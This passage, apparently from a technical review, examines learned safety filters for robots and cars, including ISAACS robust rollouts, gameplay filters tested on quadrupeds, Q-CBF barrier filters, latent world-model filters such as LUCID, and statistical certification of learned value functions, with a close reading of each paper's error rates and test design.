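For this comparison, they evaluated the critic at every point of the oracle's grid and simulated the policies from each one. They report four error rates, alongside plots for a car driving straight along the road at 1 m/s with its wheels almost straight. It isn't clear whether the rates cover the whole grid or only the states in these plots. If they cover only the plotted states, the test was fairly easy, since a car at 1 m/s can stop in about 15 cm.

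| Error | Rate | Share of which states |
|---|---|---|
| Critic marks an unsafe state as safe | 1.4% | not stated |
| Critic marks a safe state as unsafe | 20.4% | not stated |
| Learned controller fails against the oracle's disturbance | 10.4% | states that are truly safe |
| Simulation with the learned adversary predicts safety | 12% | states where the learned controller fails against the oracle's disturbance |

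The missing denominators make a large difference. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 states are safe. If the critic's two error rates are shares of all states, it rejects 2,040 safe states, about half of the safe set, and accepts 140 unsafe ones. Of the 2,100 states it marks as safe, 6.7% are then unsafe. If the false-rejection rate is instead a share of the safe states and the false-acceptance rate a share of the unsafe states, the critic rejects 816 safe states and accepts 84 unsafe ones, and 2.6% of the states it marks as safe are unsafe. In both cases, most of the critic's errors are rejections of safe states.

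The states where the learned controller fails to maintain safety are mostly near the boundary of the safe set. These failures make a safety filter more restrictive than necessary, whereas the adversary's errors, at 12%, can make the filter accept unsafe states.

Even the oracle's disturbance may not be the worst for the learned controller. It is the best attack on a perfect controller, so it may not exploit mistakes that only the learned controller makes. For instance, if the learned controller reacts badly to pushes from the left, the oracle's disturbance may still push from the right. The 10.4% is therefore a lower bound, apart from grid errors. *TreeReach*, a later project by Safe Robotics Lab, the group behind ISAACS, includes a script in its code repository that computes the best disturbance against the learned race-car controller itself, but the repository lists no results from it.

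Oh and colleagues ran this harder kind of test on a pendulum with two state variables. They froze each filter's behaviour, computed the most damaging disturbance against it on a grid, and started 20 runs near the edge of the set that the filter treats as safe. All three filters stayed safe in every run, including one built on a heuristic barrier function that is not valid under the pendulum's torque limits. So a filter with no valid proof can still get a perfect score against an attack tailored to it, at least in a test of only 20 runs.

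### The filters against the oracle's disturbance

The task policy in the runtime test was an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a standard trajectory optimiser, with a penalty for approaching obstacles and road edges. The oracle's disturbance policy applied adversarial disturbances to the car throughout. Hsu and colleagues chose 395 starting states from which the task policy alone would fail but the learned fallback policy alone would stay safe against these disturbances.

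The experiment compared several ways of deciding when the fallback policy should take over. The simplest uses the sign of the critic's value, and a variant raises the threshold from zero to 0.05. Another simulates the fallback policy against the learned adversary and checks for a failure. The robust rollout is the runtime check against all of D, with a horizon of H = 50 steps. The table gives each method's average safe rate over three seeds, with a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that remains usable near 100%. The intervals are computed as if each rate came from 395 independent runs.

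| Filter | Safe rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, threshold 0 | 94% | 91.1–95.9% |
| Critic, threshold 0.05 | 100% | 99.0–100% |
| Rollout against the learned adversary | 99% | 97.4–99.6% |
| Robust rollout, H = 50 | 100% | 99.0–100% |

The critic with a zero threshold is clearly worse than the others, with about 24 failures in 395 runs. The gap between the two rollout filters, 99% versus 100%, is much weaker evidence of a difference because it amounts to about four runs. If both filters were equally safe, all four failures would fall on the same filter about one time in eight.

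The critic's poor result is a little surprising, because its false-safe rate is 1.4%, much lower than the learned adversary's 12%. The two rates have different denominators, but under most interpretations the critic makes fewer dangerous errors per state. The critic probably did poorly because the error rates count all states equally, whereas a filter repeatedly uses the critic near the boundary, where the task policy pushes the car and small errors change the sign of the critic's value. Raising the threshold by 0.05 removed the failures, which fits this explanation.

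But Hsu and colleagues point out that this threshold needs manual tuning, which is difficult before a real deployment. They don't describe a separate set of starting states for choosing it. If they tuned it on the same 395 states, its perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

### How often each filter intervened

A filter can be safe by never letting the task policy drive, so Hsu and colleagues also measured the share of time steps in which each filter overrode that policy. The rollout against the learned adversary came close to the oracle in both safety and frequency of intervention. The robust rollout intervened more often, about as often as the critic with the raised threshold. The paper plots these frequencies but doesn't give them as numbers.

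In one example from Safe Robotics Lab's later repository, the robust filter intervened in 48% of the steps, while a new filter that explores a tree of forward-reachable sets intervened in 18%. These are demonstration runs, so they don't establish typical rates, but the difference suggests that many of the robust filter's interventions came from how it searches for a safe plan and weren't needed for safety.

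### What the 395 runs can support

Hsu and colleagues chose the 395 starting states because the fallback policy keeps the car safe from all of them, so a filter that switched to that policy at the first step and never switched back would have scored 100%. The test therefore measures whether a filter switches in time, given a fallback policy that works. This is a sensible way to compare filters, but it does not measure how safe the car would be from an arbitrary state in the true safe set, where the learned controller fails about a tenth of the time if the 10.4% applies.

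Zero failures in 395 independent runs is also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.8%, at 95% confidence, for starts chosen in the same way. If all three seeds used the same starting states, their 1,185 runs do not count as independent. *Winning a Won Game* (2026), which tests filters on another simulated race car, ran 1,000 races per filter and reported confidence intervals. Its own filter was safe in 98.0% of races (96.9–98.7%), and a filter that only avoids failure was safe in 98.2% (97.2–98.9%). The overlapping intervals show no clear difference in safety between the two.

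The theorem is supposed to guarantee safety for the robust rollout, which the sample cannot do, but only from a starting state with a certified plan. Hsu and colleagues chose the starting states by simulating a single disturbance policy, and they don't report how many of the 395 had a certified plan.

Where the theorem applies, it covers only 51 steps, or 5.1 seconds, from the last certified plan. The limit exists because the tested filter doesn't require plans to end in an invariant set. Such a set would be harder to find here than for the car facing a wall, since the drift can push a parked car off the road.

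### The 5% allowance for linearisation error

When computing the reachable sets, Hsu and colleagues enlarged the disturbance bound by 5% in every dimension, from 0.1 to 0.105. They used this margin instead of the proven bound on linearisation error that the theorem requires.

Suppose the plan is to drive straight along the road at 2 m/s, but the car's heading is off by φ radians. Its forward speed is then 2 cos φ m/s, about φ² m/s lower than planned, while the linear approximation predicts no loss. This error exceeds the 0.005 m/s allowance for forward motion once φ passes 0.07 radians, or about 4°. Without steering corrections, the heading disturbance alone could turn the car that far in 0.7 seconds.

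The allowance might still have been large enough in these runs. It applies at every step, including early ones where the real error is close to zero, and the tracking controller may have kept the heading well within 4°. But nobody proved it was large enough, so the experiment tested a close approximation of the filter certified by the theorem.

This kind of computation can properly bound the error from a linear approximation. *Power System CBFs* (2026) uses zonotopes, as the ISAACS filter does, to compute reachable sets for electricity grids. At each step it adds an interval that contains the second-order remainder, which the linear approximation leaves out. In one case with a gentle change in load and 1% forecast uncertainty, the resulting set contained all 50 sampled trajectories and stayed within the voltage limits.

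### Five dimensions do not test scaling

The car's state has few enough variables for an exact solver, so the results don't show how the errors grow in larger systems. Hsu and colleagues say they did not set out to demonstrate scaling, which they think earlier work on reinforcement learning has established. That work shows that networks can learn policies for large systems, but not that a learned adversary stays as close to the worst case when the state has 36 variables, or that the reachable sets stay small enough for plans to pass the check.

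Hsu and colleagues were also testing ISAACS on a quadruped robot with a 36-dimensional state, work they describe on their conference poster as still in progress. In a preview, the robot resisted kicks and tugs on a rope, but its filter relied on the learned value, without the robust rollout that provides the guarantee.

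## Filters for legged robots and learned world models

The robust rollout needs equations of motion that a linear approximation fits well near the plan. Walking robots rarely meet this condition, because the forces on the body jump whenever a foot lands or lifts off, and engineers often have only a physics simulator that returns the next state. Covering all of D also makes the filter more restrictive. Nguyen and colleagues report that on the race car, the robust rollout overrode the task policy about five times as often as an exact least-restrictive filter. Later filters for larger systems test each input against a single learned disturbance instead, which is faster and less restrictive, but the theorem no longer applies.

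### Gameplay filters

The gameplay filter of Nguyen and colleagues simulates a match between the fallback policy and the learned adversary before it lets a task input through. The simulation starts from the robot's current state and applies the task input first, then the fallback policy's inputs, for up to H steps in total. The adversary picks the disturbance at every step, including the first. If the simulated robot reaches a target set T, such as a stable stance, without falling, the task policy stays in control. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

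A match is one trajectory, so the filter can use an off-the-shelf simulator without knowing its equations. Nguyen and colleagues simulated 300 steps, or three seconds, on one laptop processor core. The robot queried this computer over a wireless link about 3.5 times a second, and the link caused roughly 70% of the delay. Because the result arrives late, the filter uses it to choose which controller runs the robot during the next block of steps rather than at the step where the simulation started.

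Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on two four-legged robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2, each with 36 state variables and 12 joints to control. At each step, the adversary pushes or pulls the torso with up to 50 N, choosing three numbers for the force and three for the point where it acts. A robot has fallen if any part other than a foot touches the ground. T contains low stances with all four feet down and almost no motion, where a simple position controller keeps the robot standing. Nguyen and colleagues chose T from experience and did not prove that the robot can stay in it.

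When the plan had to end in T, the filter kept every simulated run safe even with a horizon of only ten steps, although it intervened more often than with a longer one. A version that only required the robot not to fall within the horizon did worse at short horizons than no filter at all. Fallback policies trained with ISAACS only to avoid falling also did poorly. They overreacted on the real robot and flipped it over before anyone had pulled on it.

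### What a simulated fall proves

The simulation uses the same fallback network that would control the real robot. If the simulator is accurate, the only uncertain part of the match is the disturbance. A simulated fall therefore proves that some disturbance in D defeats the fallback policy after this task input, even if the adversary is a poor one. A critic's negative output proves nothing of the kind. (The filter also counts a match as lost when time runs out before the robot reaches T, and such a loss is no proof of danger.)

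A win shows only that the fallback policy survives one disturbance. Engineers can therefore trust most of a gameplay filter's interventions, but not its decisions to let an action through. They can trust the robust rollout when it permits an action, but its interventions may be unnecessary.

### Tests on real and simulated quadrupeds

In the S40 tests, a person pulled the walking robot with a rope. In separate runs, the robot crossed a slope and foam mounds up to 15 cm high. The critic filter in the table switches to the fallback policy when the learned value drops below a tuned threshold.

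| Result | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a fall, with tugs | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Tugs of up to about 55 N withstood | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Runs without a fall, uneven ground | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The weakest tug that brought down the robot with the gameplay filter peaked at 52.7 N, just outside the bound. With the critic filter, a tug of 40 N was enough. Seven safe runs against four is weak evidence on its own, since two equally good filters would have more than a one-in-three chance of differing by at least that much. The difference on uneven ground is harder to attribute to chance, although the adversary had trained only on flat ground. The gameplay filter made the robot safer there but slower. Successful runs averaged 41 seconds with it and 16 seconds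 without a filter.

On the Go2, the gameplay filter prevented a fall in eight of ten runs and failed only at forces above 104 N. The manufacturer's walking controller did so in seven of ten and failed only above 94 N. Neither let the robot fall in its five runs with forces below 50 N, so this test shows little difference between them.

In a much harder test in simulation, Nguyen and colleagues froze each controller, trained a new adversary to defeat it, and played 1,000 games for every pairing of controller and adversary, using the same starting states each time. The table gives the share of games without a fall.

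| Controller | Random pushes | Adversary trained against the gameplay filter | Adversary trained against the critic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 84% | 3% | 45% |
| Critic filter | 86% | 10% | 44% |
| Fallback policy alone | 88% | 17% | 44% |
| Task policy alone | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The gameplay filter survived only 3% of games against the adversary trained to exploit it. Nguyen and colleagues partly credit the filter for this result, because it forced the adversary to learn attacks that also work on every other controller. But the fallback policy alone survived 17% of games against the same adversary, so the filter must have let the task policy continue in some games where an earlier switch would have prevented failure. Nobody knows how many of the starting states a perfect controller could have survived, so the 3% is hard to judge as an absolute figure. The result does show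 that the adversary inside the filter was far from the worst case. Tests with random pushes would not have revealed this, and a person pulling the robot with a rope doesn't search for the worst pull either.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method should not be "placed in sole charge of a truly safety-critical system".

### Adjusting the input instead of replacing it

A gameplay filter still switches between two policies. The Q-CBF filter of Oh and colleagues (a control barrier function built on a critic Q) changes the task input only as much as necessary. It builds on their result that the exact V is a valid barrier function, with the condition V(x′) ≥ β(V(x)) for every d in D, where β is increasing, β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. To express this condition through a critic, define

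Q(x, u, d) = min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }

In each state with V(x) ≥ 0, the filter applies the input closest to the task policy's that satisfies

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

The fallback policy's input always meets this constraint, because its worst-case Q is exactly V(x). Q is never larger than the value of the next state, so any input that meets the constraint gives, for every d in D,

V(x′) ≥ Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x)) ≥ 0

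which is the barrier condition. The term g(x) in Q excludes nothing extra, since g(x) ≥ V(x) ≥ β(V(x)) in every safe state. Writing the condition with Q has a practical advantage: a trained critic returns Q(x, u, d) directly, so the filter doesn't have to predict the next state.

Suppose the car with unreliable brakes is moving at 6 m/s and its task policy never brakes. At that speed, V is the distance to the wall minus 6 m, and a tenth of a second of coasting lowers V by 0.6 m. A least-restrictive filter lets the car coast until V is below 0.6 m and then brakes fully. With healthy brakes, each braking step raises V by about 0.2 m, so V soon exceeds 0.6 m again and the filter releases the brakes for a step. The car ends up alternating between about three steps of full braking and one of coasting, a rapid switching that engineers call chattering.

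With β(r) = 0.9r, V may lose at most a tenth of its size per step, even if the brakes are at their weakest. At 6 m/s, the minimum braking is then:

| V | Braking required |
|---|---|
| 6 m or more | none |
| 3 m | about 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 m | about 3.5 m/s² |
| 0 m | 4 m/s² (full) |

The car starts braking earlier and increases the force gradually. β determines how early. If β(r) = r, the car is not allowed to lose any value, so it has to brake fully at any distance from the wall. A β close to zero brings back the last-moment switch.

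Gradual braking should also make errors in a learned value less harmful. The Q-CBF filter begins to act while V is still large, whereas a switching filter acts only when V is close to zero, where a small error changes its sign. Gradual braking helps less if the task policy keeps pushing towards the boundary under a strong disturbance, because V can shrink by a tenth at every step, leaving only 0.5% of its starting value after 50 steps.

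### The pendulum and the simulated quadruped

For a pendulum held upright, Oh and colleagues could compare the learned value with a grid solution. The angle θ from vertical and the angular speed ω follow

θ changes at the rate ω
ω changes at the rate 10 sin θ + u/2 + (F/2) cos θ

with a control u of up to 20 and a disturbance F of up to 2 in either direction. The pendulum fails when it leans more than 60°. The fastest swing through the vertical that full opposing control can still stop in time follows from

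ω²/2 = ∫ (10 − 10 sin θ − cos θ) dθ ≈ 4.6, from θ = 0 to 60°

which gives about 3.0 rad/s. A hand-designed barrier function that is valid for this pendulum allows only 0.98 rad/s there, and the heuristic one from earlier work allows 0.5 rad/s. The set that the learned value marks as safe nearly matches the grid solution. Since all three filters survived the attacks tailored to them, what the learned value adds here is freedom of movement.

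In the quadruped test, a simulated Go2 had to walk to the right while an adversary pushed its torso with up to 50 N. The robot stayed safe in 100% of runs with the Q-CBF filter, 38% with the least-restrictive filter and 16% with no filter, over 50 runs each. The least-restrictive filter chattered so much that the robot often made little progress. The Q-CBF filter changed the task input by much smaller amounts at each step.

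The gap between 100% and 38% is far too large to be chance, but the test favoured the Q-CBF filter. The filter uses an adversary network to evaluate each candidate input, and the same network supplied the pushes in all the test runs, so the filter could predict the attacks. The robustness theorem is only local, so it doesn't cover very different adversaries. Nobody trained a new adversary against the frozen filter, although doing so had reduced the gameplay filter to 3%. The least-restrictive filter might also have done better with a higher threshold, which was enough to remove its failures on the race car.

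### Jumping a gap and staying safe afterwards

A filter that only prevents falls does not make a robot jump over a gap, since the robot can stay safe on the near side. *Winning a Won Game*, from September 2026, extends the Q-CBF filter to strict reach-avoid-stay tasks, in which the robot has to reach a target, avoid failure throughout and never leave the target after first entering it.

The method learns two values in sequence. Let ℓ(x) again be zero or more exactly when x is in the target. The stay value V_S is an ordinary safety value with the margin min{g, ℓ}, so leaving the target counts as a failure. It is zero or more in the states where the robot can remain in the target safely forever. Those states become the goal of a second, reach-avoid value V_R, whose margin is

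min{ g(x), max{ −ℓ(x), V_S(x) } }

This margin is negative if the robot has failed, or if it is inside the target in a state it cannot maintain, such as when it lands too fast to stay upright. The filter applies the Q-CBF condition with V_R until the robot reaches a state where V_S is at least zero, and with V_S after that.

With exact values, the filter preserves the robot's ability to complete the task from almost every state where completion is possible. But it doesn't force the robot to complete the task. If the task policy makes the robot stand still on the near side, the filter lets it stay there.

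In the main test, a Go2 robot had to cross a 25 cm gap. The task policy only walked towards the far side, so the filter's corrections had to produce the jump. In simulation, an adversary pushed the torso with up to 30 N of force, and each filter had 1,000 attempts.

| Filter | No failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
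| Reach-avoid | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Strict reach-avoid-stay | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The reach-avoid filter got the robot across almost as often, but the robot frequently fell on landing because that filter's value does not depend on what happens after arrival. The strict filter still failed in 13% of attempts. An exact filter would never fail from a state where success is possible, so these failures come from errors in the learned values or from starting states where success was impossible. As in the earlier quadruped test, the pushes came from the adversary trained for the filter. The real robot also made the jump, but the paper gives no success rate for it.

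In the same paper's simulated car races, which had no disturbance, the strict filter allowed an average of 9.6 successful overtakes per race, compared with 1.0 for a filter that only avoids collisions. The two filters had nearly the same safe rate.

### Failures that engineers cannot write down

All these filters need a formula for the margin g and a simulator for the dynamics. For a robot arm that must not spill an open bag of sweets, neither exists. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace both with networks trained on camera images. A world model compresses the images into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts the next z for each input. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier trained on these labels supplies the margin g(z). Reinforcement learning inside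 the world model then solves

V(z) = min{ g(z), max over u of the expected value of V(z′) }

with the usual discounting added. The result is called a latent safety filter.

The first test used a car with three state variables, for which a grid solution exists. The world model was trained only on images and the car's heading, from 2,000 recordings of random driving. The learned value wrongly marked 0.5% of all states as safe and 2.2% as unsafe. For a value learned from the true state and dynamics, these error rates were 1.3% and 1.1%, so working from images reduced overall accuracy only slightly here. When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. That error is cautious, but a model trained without examples of a dangerous effect, such as a slippery floor, will wrongly classify unsafe states as safe.

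In a simulated task where an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of 50 runs. When a real arm picked up the open bag, the filter reduced spills from 11 of 15 runs to 4 of 15, and only one sweet fell out in three of those four. The training data for the real arm included 150 recordings of deliberate spills, because the filter can only prevent outcomes that the world model can predict. Nakamura and colleagues state that the method has no formal assurance, since the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

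### An adversary over the model's predictions

The equation above averages over the predicted outcomes. Suppose an action has a 70% chance of leading to a state with value +0.6 and a 30% chance of leading to a state with value −0.4, from which failure is unavoidable. The average is +0.3, so the filter allows the action despite the 30% chance of failure.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, from October 2026, adds the missing opponent. Its method, LUCID, lets an adversary network shift the world model's predicted distribution for the next latent state, within limits, towards outcomes with a low safety value. The filter then solves

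V(z) = min{ g(z), max over u, min over allowed predictions, of the expected value of V(z′) }

with soft actor-critic, as ISAACS does for physical disturbances. Nobody has to name the disturbance. If the recordings show an egg sometimes sticking to a spatula and sometimes sliding off, the spread of the predictions contains both outcomes, and the adversary can choose the worse one.

In one simulated test, an arm tilted one block so that a second slid off it onto a third, while the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied from run to run. With one task policy, 54% of runs failed without a filter, and the ordinary latent safety filter did not reduce failures. With LUCID, 19% of runs failed, and the share of successful runs rose from 44% to 73%. When the physics never varied, LUCID reduced failures from 39% with the ordinary filter to 18%. The remaining uncertainty in that case came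 from errors in the world model and from the images, which don't show a block's exact angle.

The researchers tested LUCID on a real robot arm that serves a fried egg from a spatula, and varied the friction by covering the spatula with different kinds of tape. They replayed 50 recorded motions on three surfaces, and LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. They also used the adversary without a fallback policy to choose among eight plans proposed by a task policy, based on how each would turn out in a bad but plausible case. This raised the success rate from 35% to 70% over 20 trials.

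### Choosing the disturbance bound

For the quadrupeds, engineers set the bound on the disturbance force by hand, for example at 50 N, which is about the weight of 5 kg. Nguyen and colleagues compare such a bound to the load limit of an elevator, which has to carry every load up to 300 kg, not just 95% of them. Anyone can check whether a tug was within the limit, and in their rope tests an instrument sounded an alert when the force reached 80% and 100% of it. If the filter seems too cautious, engineers can look at the simulated fall that triggered each intervention and decide whether the robot needs to withstand that disturbance.

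The 50 N bound also has to account for every difference between the simulator and the real robot. A weak motor or a slippery floor doesn't act like a push on the torso, and Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how much of the difference the bound covers. The runs on uneven ground suggest it covers a good deal. For the gap jump, the bound was 30 N, again partly to allow for simulator error.

A latent space has no physical units such as newtons, so LUCID derives the adversary's limits from data. The first limit is on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the shifted prediction and the original. To set it, LUCID uses recordings that the world model has not trained on and measures how far each actual next state was from its prediction. It keeps the largest value from each recording and, in the car tests, sets the limit to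 cover 99% of recordings, a form of conformal calibration. The second limit excludes latent states unlike any in the training data. Without it, the adversary can produce impossible futures, such as a block that falls for no reason.

The correct safe set is known for a simulated car that drifts by up to 0.3 m/s in each direction, so this example shows how much the limits matter.

| Adversary's limits | Unsafe states marked safe | Safe states marked unsafe |
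|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Half the calibrated radius | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated radius | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Twice the calibrated radius | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| Calibrated radius, unfamiliar states allowed | 0.0% | 75.9% |

Doubling the radius makes the filter nearly useless, and halving it removes most of the benefit of the adversary. An engineer would have little chance of guessing the right radius in latent space, whereas a wrong guess in newtons is at least easy to interpret.

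The calibrated radius still missed 6.6% of the unsafe states, even in a test where the recordings covered the disturbance well. Its coverage holds for new recordings made under the same conditions, but the adversary steers the predictions towards rarer situations, where coverage may be lower. Training only penalizes the adversary for exceeding either limit, so it can still do so. Whatever the radius, the adversary cannot produce an outcome that the world model never learned to represent, such as an egg on a spatula far oilier than any in the recordings.

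## Certifying a learned value function after training

Engineers can certify a filter after its networks are trained, or restrict the training so that the result is easier to certify. Most of these certificates show that the fallback policy works from certain states, which is enough for safety even though it doesn't show that the learned value is correct.

### Sampling states and counting failures

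The test that takes the least computation treats the trained networks as a black box. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) start with a trained value function and its policy, from DeepReach or any other method. They choose a level δ and define the claimed safe set S as all states with a learned value of at least δ. They then draw N states independently from S, simulate the policy from each for a fixed time, and count the failures, k. This is a form of scenario optimization, which replaces a condition on all cases with the same condition on randomly drawn ones.

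Suppose the true failure rate in S were ε. The chance of seeing k or fewer failures would then be

(sum over i from 0 to k) of (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

If this is at most β, the test supports the claim that no more than a share ε of S is unsafe, with confidence 1 − β. With no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ. For a failure rate of 1% and a confidence of 99.9%, N must be at least

ln 0.001 / ln 0.99 = 687.3

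so 688 failure-free runs are enough. If one run fails, the same claim needs 920 runs, and if five fail it needs about 1,640.

Increasing confidence requires far fewer extra runs than lowering the failure rate. At a 1% failure rate, reducing β from 0.001 to 10⁻¹⁶ raises the number of failure-free runs required from 688 to 3,666. Reducing the failure rate to 0.01% while keeping β at 0.001 raises it to about 69,000. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula, so 688 runs suffice for both a two-variable car and a 36-variable quadruped, although each quadruped run takes longer to simulate.

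When too many runs fail, engineers raise δ and test the smaller set. An earlier method by Lin and Bansal could certify only a set in which no sample had failed, so a single badly misjudged state could exclude a large part of S. They compared it with the method that tolerates some failures on a problem with nine state variables, in which three cars must not collide, using about 3.7 million samples. With the earlier method they certified a set as 99.999% safe, and with the newer one they certified a set 45% larger as 99.974% safe.

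The formula holds for a set chosen before the samples are drawn. Trying 100 levels of δ and keeping the best can multiply the chance of a wrong certificate by 100. Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶, so the chance would still be only 10⁻¹⁴.

The simulations can also improve the value function's estimate of where the policy works. Lin and Bansal left the policy unchanged and retrained the value function to predict the smallest margin the policy had achieved, weighting overly cautious errors a thousandth as much as optimistic ones. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the certified set grew by 2.3% for the three cars and by 9.6% for a rocket with six state variables. When the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones, the original value function yielded no certifiable set, while the retrained one yielded a set covering 19% of the states.

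Lin and Bansal reach the same bound through conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to bound a predictor's errors. They also prove that split conformal prediction, the usual form, is a special case of the scenario approach. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the gap between a learned value and the safety that the learned policy achieves from the same state.

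### Where a low failure rate can mislead

A 1% failure rate is an average over S, and the unsafe 1% can all lie in one place, such as just in front of a particular obstacle. A robot that always starts there would fail every time. The certificate doesn't show whether the robot's current state is in the safe 99%.

The failure rate in use also depends on how often the machine visits each state. If it visits some states 100 times as often as they appear in the sample, a certified failure rate of 0.01% can become 1%. A safety filter makes this problem worse because it switches to the fallback policy in a thin layer of states just inside the boundary of S. If that layer makes up 1% of the sampled volume, the fallback policy could fail at every handover even with a certified failure rate of 1%.

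Testing closer to the machine's current situation reduces this problem. *From Global to Local* (2026) includes a check that evaluates the learned value at 468 positions, spaced 0.1 m apart, given an opponent's current position. The check simulates 30 steps from all 468 positions in one batch on a GPU.

The largest remaining gap is that Lin and Bansal simulate no disturbances and leave the worst case to future work. Adding a learned adversary or random disturbances to the simulations would not fully close it. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set contains a future sample with the stated probability but may be far from the full reachable set, which includes the rare outcomes that an adversary would choose.

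### Adjusting the threshold while the filter runs

Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that the order of test cases doesn't matter, which isn't true of successive states in one trajectory. The adaptive filter of Huriot and colleagues therefore corrects itself as it runs. At each step, it compares the critic's last estimate with the training target, which it can compute once the next observation arrives. It records how far the estimate exceeded the target and uses these records to set a margin q. The task policy's next input must clear the usual threshold by at least q.

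An error occurs when an estimate exceeds its target by more than q. The filter then updates a running number αₜ, which determines how large a cushion to take from the records:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, α is the error rate the engineer will accept, and λ sets how quickly αₜ changes. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers αₜ by 0.04, which enlarges the cushion, and a step without an error raises it by 0.01, so four steps without an error offset one error. If αₜ gets close to zero, the cushion becomes infinite and the fallback policy takes over.

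After T steps, the share of errors exceeds α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (λT)

With α₁ = 0.2 initially, the bound is 0.17 after 100 steps and 0.017 after 1,000. It requires no knowledge of the dynamics and holds even if conditions change while the machine is running.

However, the bound concerns the learned value, not collisions, which is why this filter didn't react to the slippery zone in Cao and Bansal's test. The bound is also an average, so at α = 0.2 it allows 800 correct steps followed by 200 consecutive errors. Huriot and colleagues also state that the same limit applies to the steps taken by the task policy alone, but this doesn't follow, because all the errors could fall in those steps. In their harder test, the task policy drove for about 576 of 1,000 steps at α = 0.2, so if all 200 errors fell in those steps, they would make up about 35% of them.

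In the simpler test, a simulated car had to reach a goal five times, guided by overhead images. The table gives the average number of steps, out of about 600, in which the learned value was below the threshold of 0.1.

| Dynamics | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random steering errors | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Random speed errors | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
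| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

With α at 0.2, the theorem would have allowed about 120 such steps. The filter did far better than that, so the guarantee explains little of the result.

### Certifying a whole neighbourhood

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, prove safety against every disturbance in D. Their task is to reach a target without failing on the way. They train a controller and an adversary on the equation

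V(x) = max over u, min over d, of min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), γV(x′) } }

where ℓ(x) is again the margin for the target. As with the reachability-preserving operator, any γ below 1 gives the correct set in the exact solution. If γ is also small enough, V is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its slope has a fixed limit, which seems to speed up learning.

Since training may still end with a wrong value, Li and colleagues certify the policy's behaviour instead. They simulate the policy for T steps without a disturbance and keep the planned states and inputs. Suppose the real machine starts within a distance r₀ of the planned start. If one step can increase the distance between two states by at most a factor L, and a disturbance can add at most m, then the machine's distance from the plan obeys

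rₜ₊₁ ≤ L rₜ + m

The plan passes if it reaches the target at some step and stays safe at every step up to then, with enough margin each time to absorb this distance. Applying the stored inputs from any state within r₀ of the start then reaches the target safely, whatever the disturbance. The proof uses neither the critic nor the learned adversary.

The distance can grow quickly. With r₀ = 0.1 and m = 0.01, it reaches 0.42 after 15 steps if L is 1.05, and 2.26 if L is 1.2. The runtime check in ISAACS limits this growth with a tracking controller, but the inputs here stay fixed. Li and colleagues offer a second certificate that is often tighter but slower to compute. It bounds the dynamics from above and below by linear functions and uses second-order cone programming, a type of convex optimization, to find the worst state the machine could reach.

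Both certificates were tested on a race between two small drones, with 12 state variables, and on a simulated highway overtaking manoeuvre, with ten. The certificates used horizons of 15 and 30 steps and were fast enough to run ten times a second. Under random disturbances, the learned policy succeeded from 88.9% of the states in the learned set for the drones and 99.2% for the highway. In both tests, it succeeded every time from states certified by cone programming.

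In tests with real drones, all 50 runs that started in the certified set succeeded, after Li and colleagues excluded a few crashes that they blamed on low batteries or on sunlight disrupting the position sensors. Excluding these crashes is fair when testing the theorem, because its model includes neither problem, but anyone who flies the drones will face both. The model is also simple, treating each drone's acceleration along each axis as a direct input and allowing the other drone to deviate from its expected acceleration by at most 0.1 m/s².

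Because the certificate covers a ball of states, it tolerates some error in measuring the current state, which the ISAACS theorem does not. The computation needed for one certificate grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but certifying a whole region in advance can require a very large number of certificates. In 12 dimensions, covering a cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 750 billion balls of radius 0.1, so for systems of this size the method is practical mainly for states near the machine's current state or for a small region.

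### Learning from the conservative side

Training can also push a value function to err on the side of caution. Jang and Xiao train a function W so that it never exceeds the safety margin and, wherever W is zero or more, some input keeps it from falling over time. If W meets both conditions, it is called a subsolution, and every state it marks as safe is truly safe, by the same reasoning as for the exact V.

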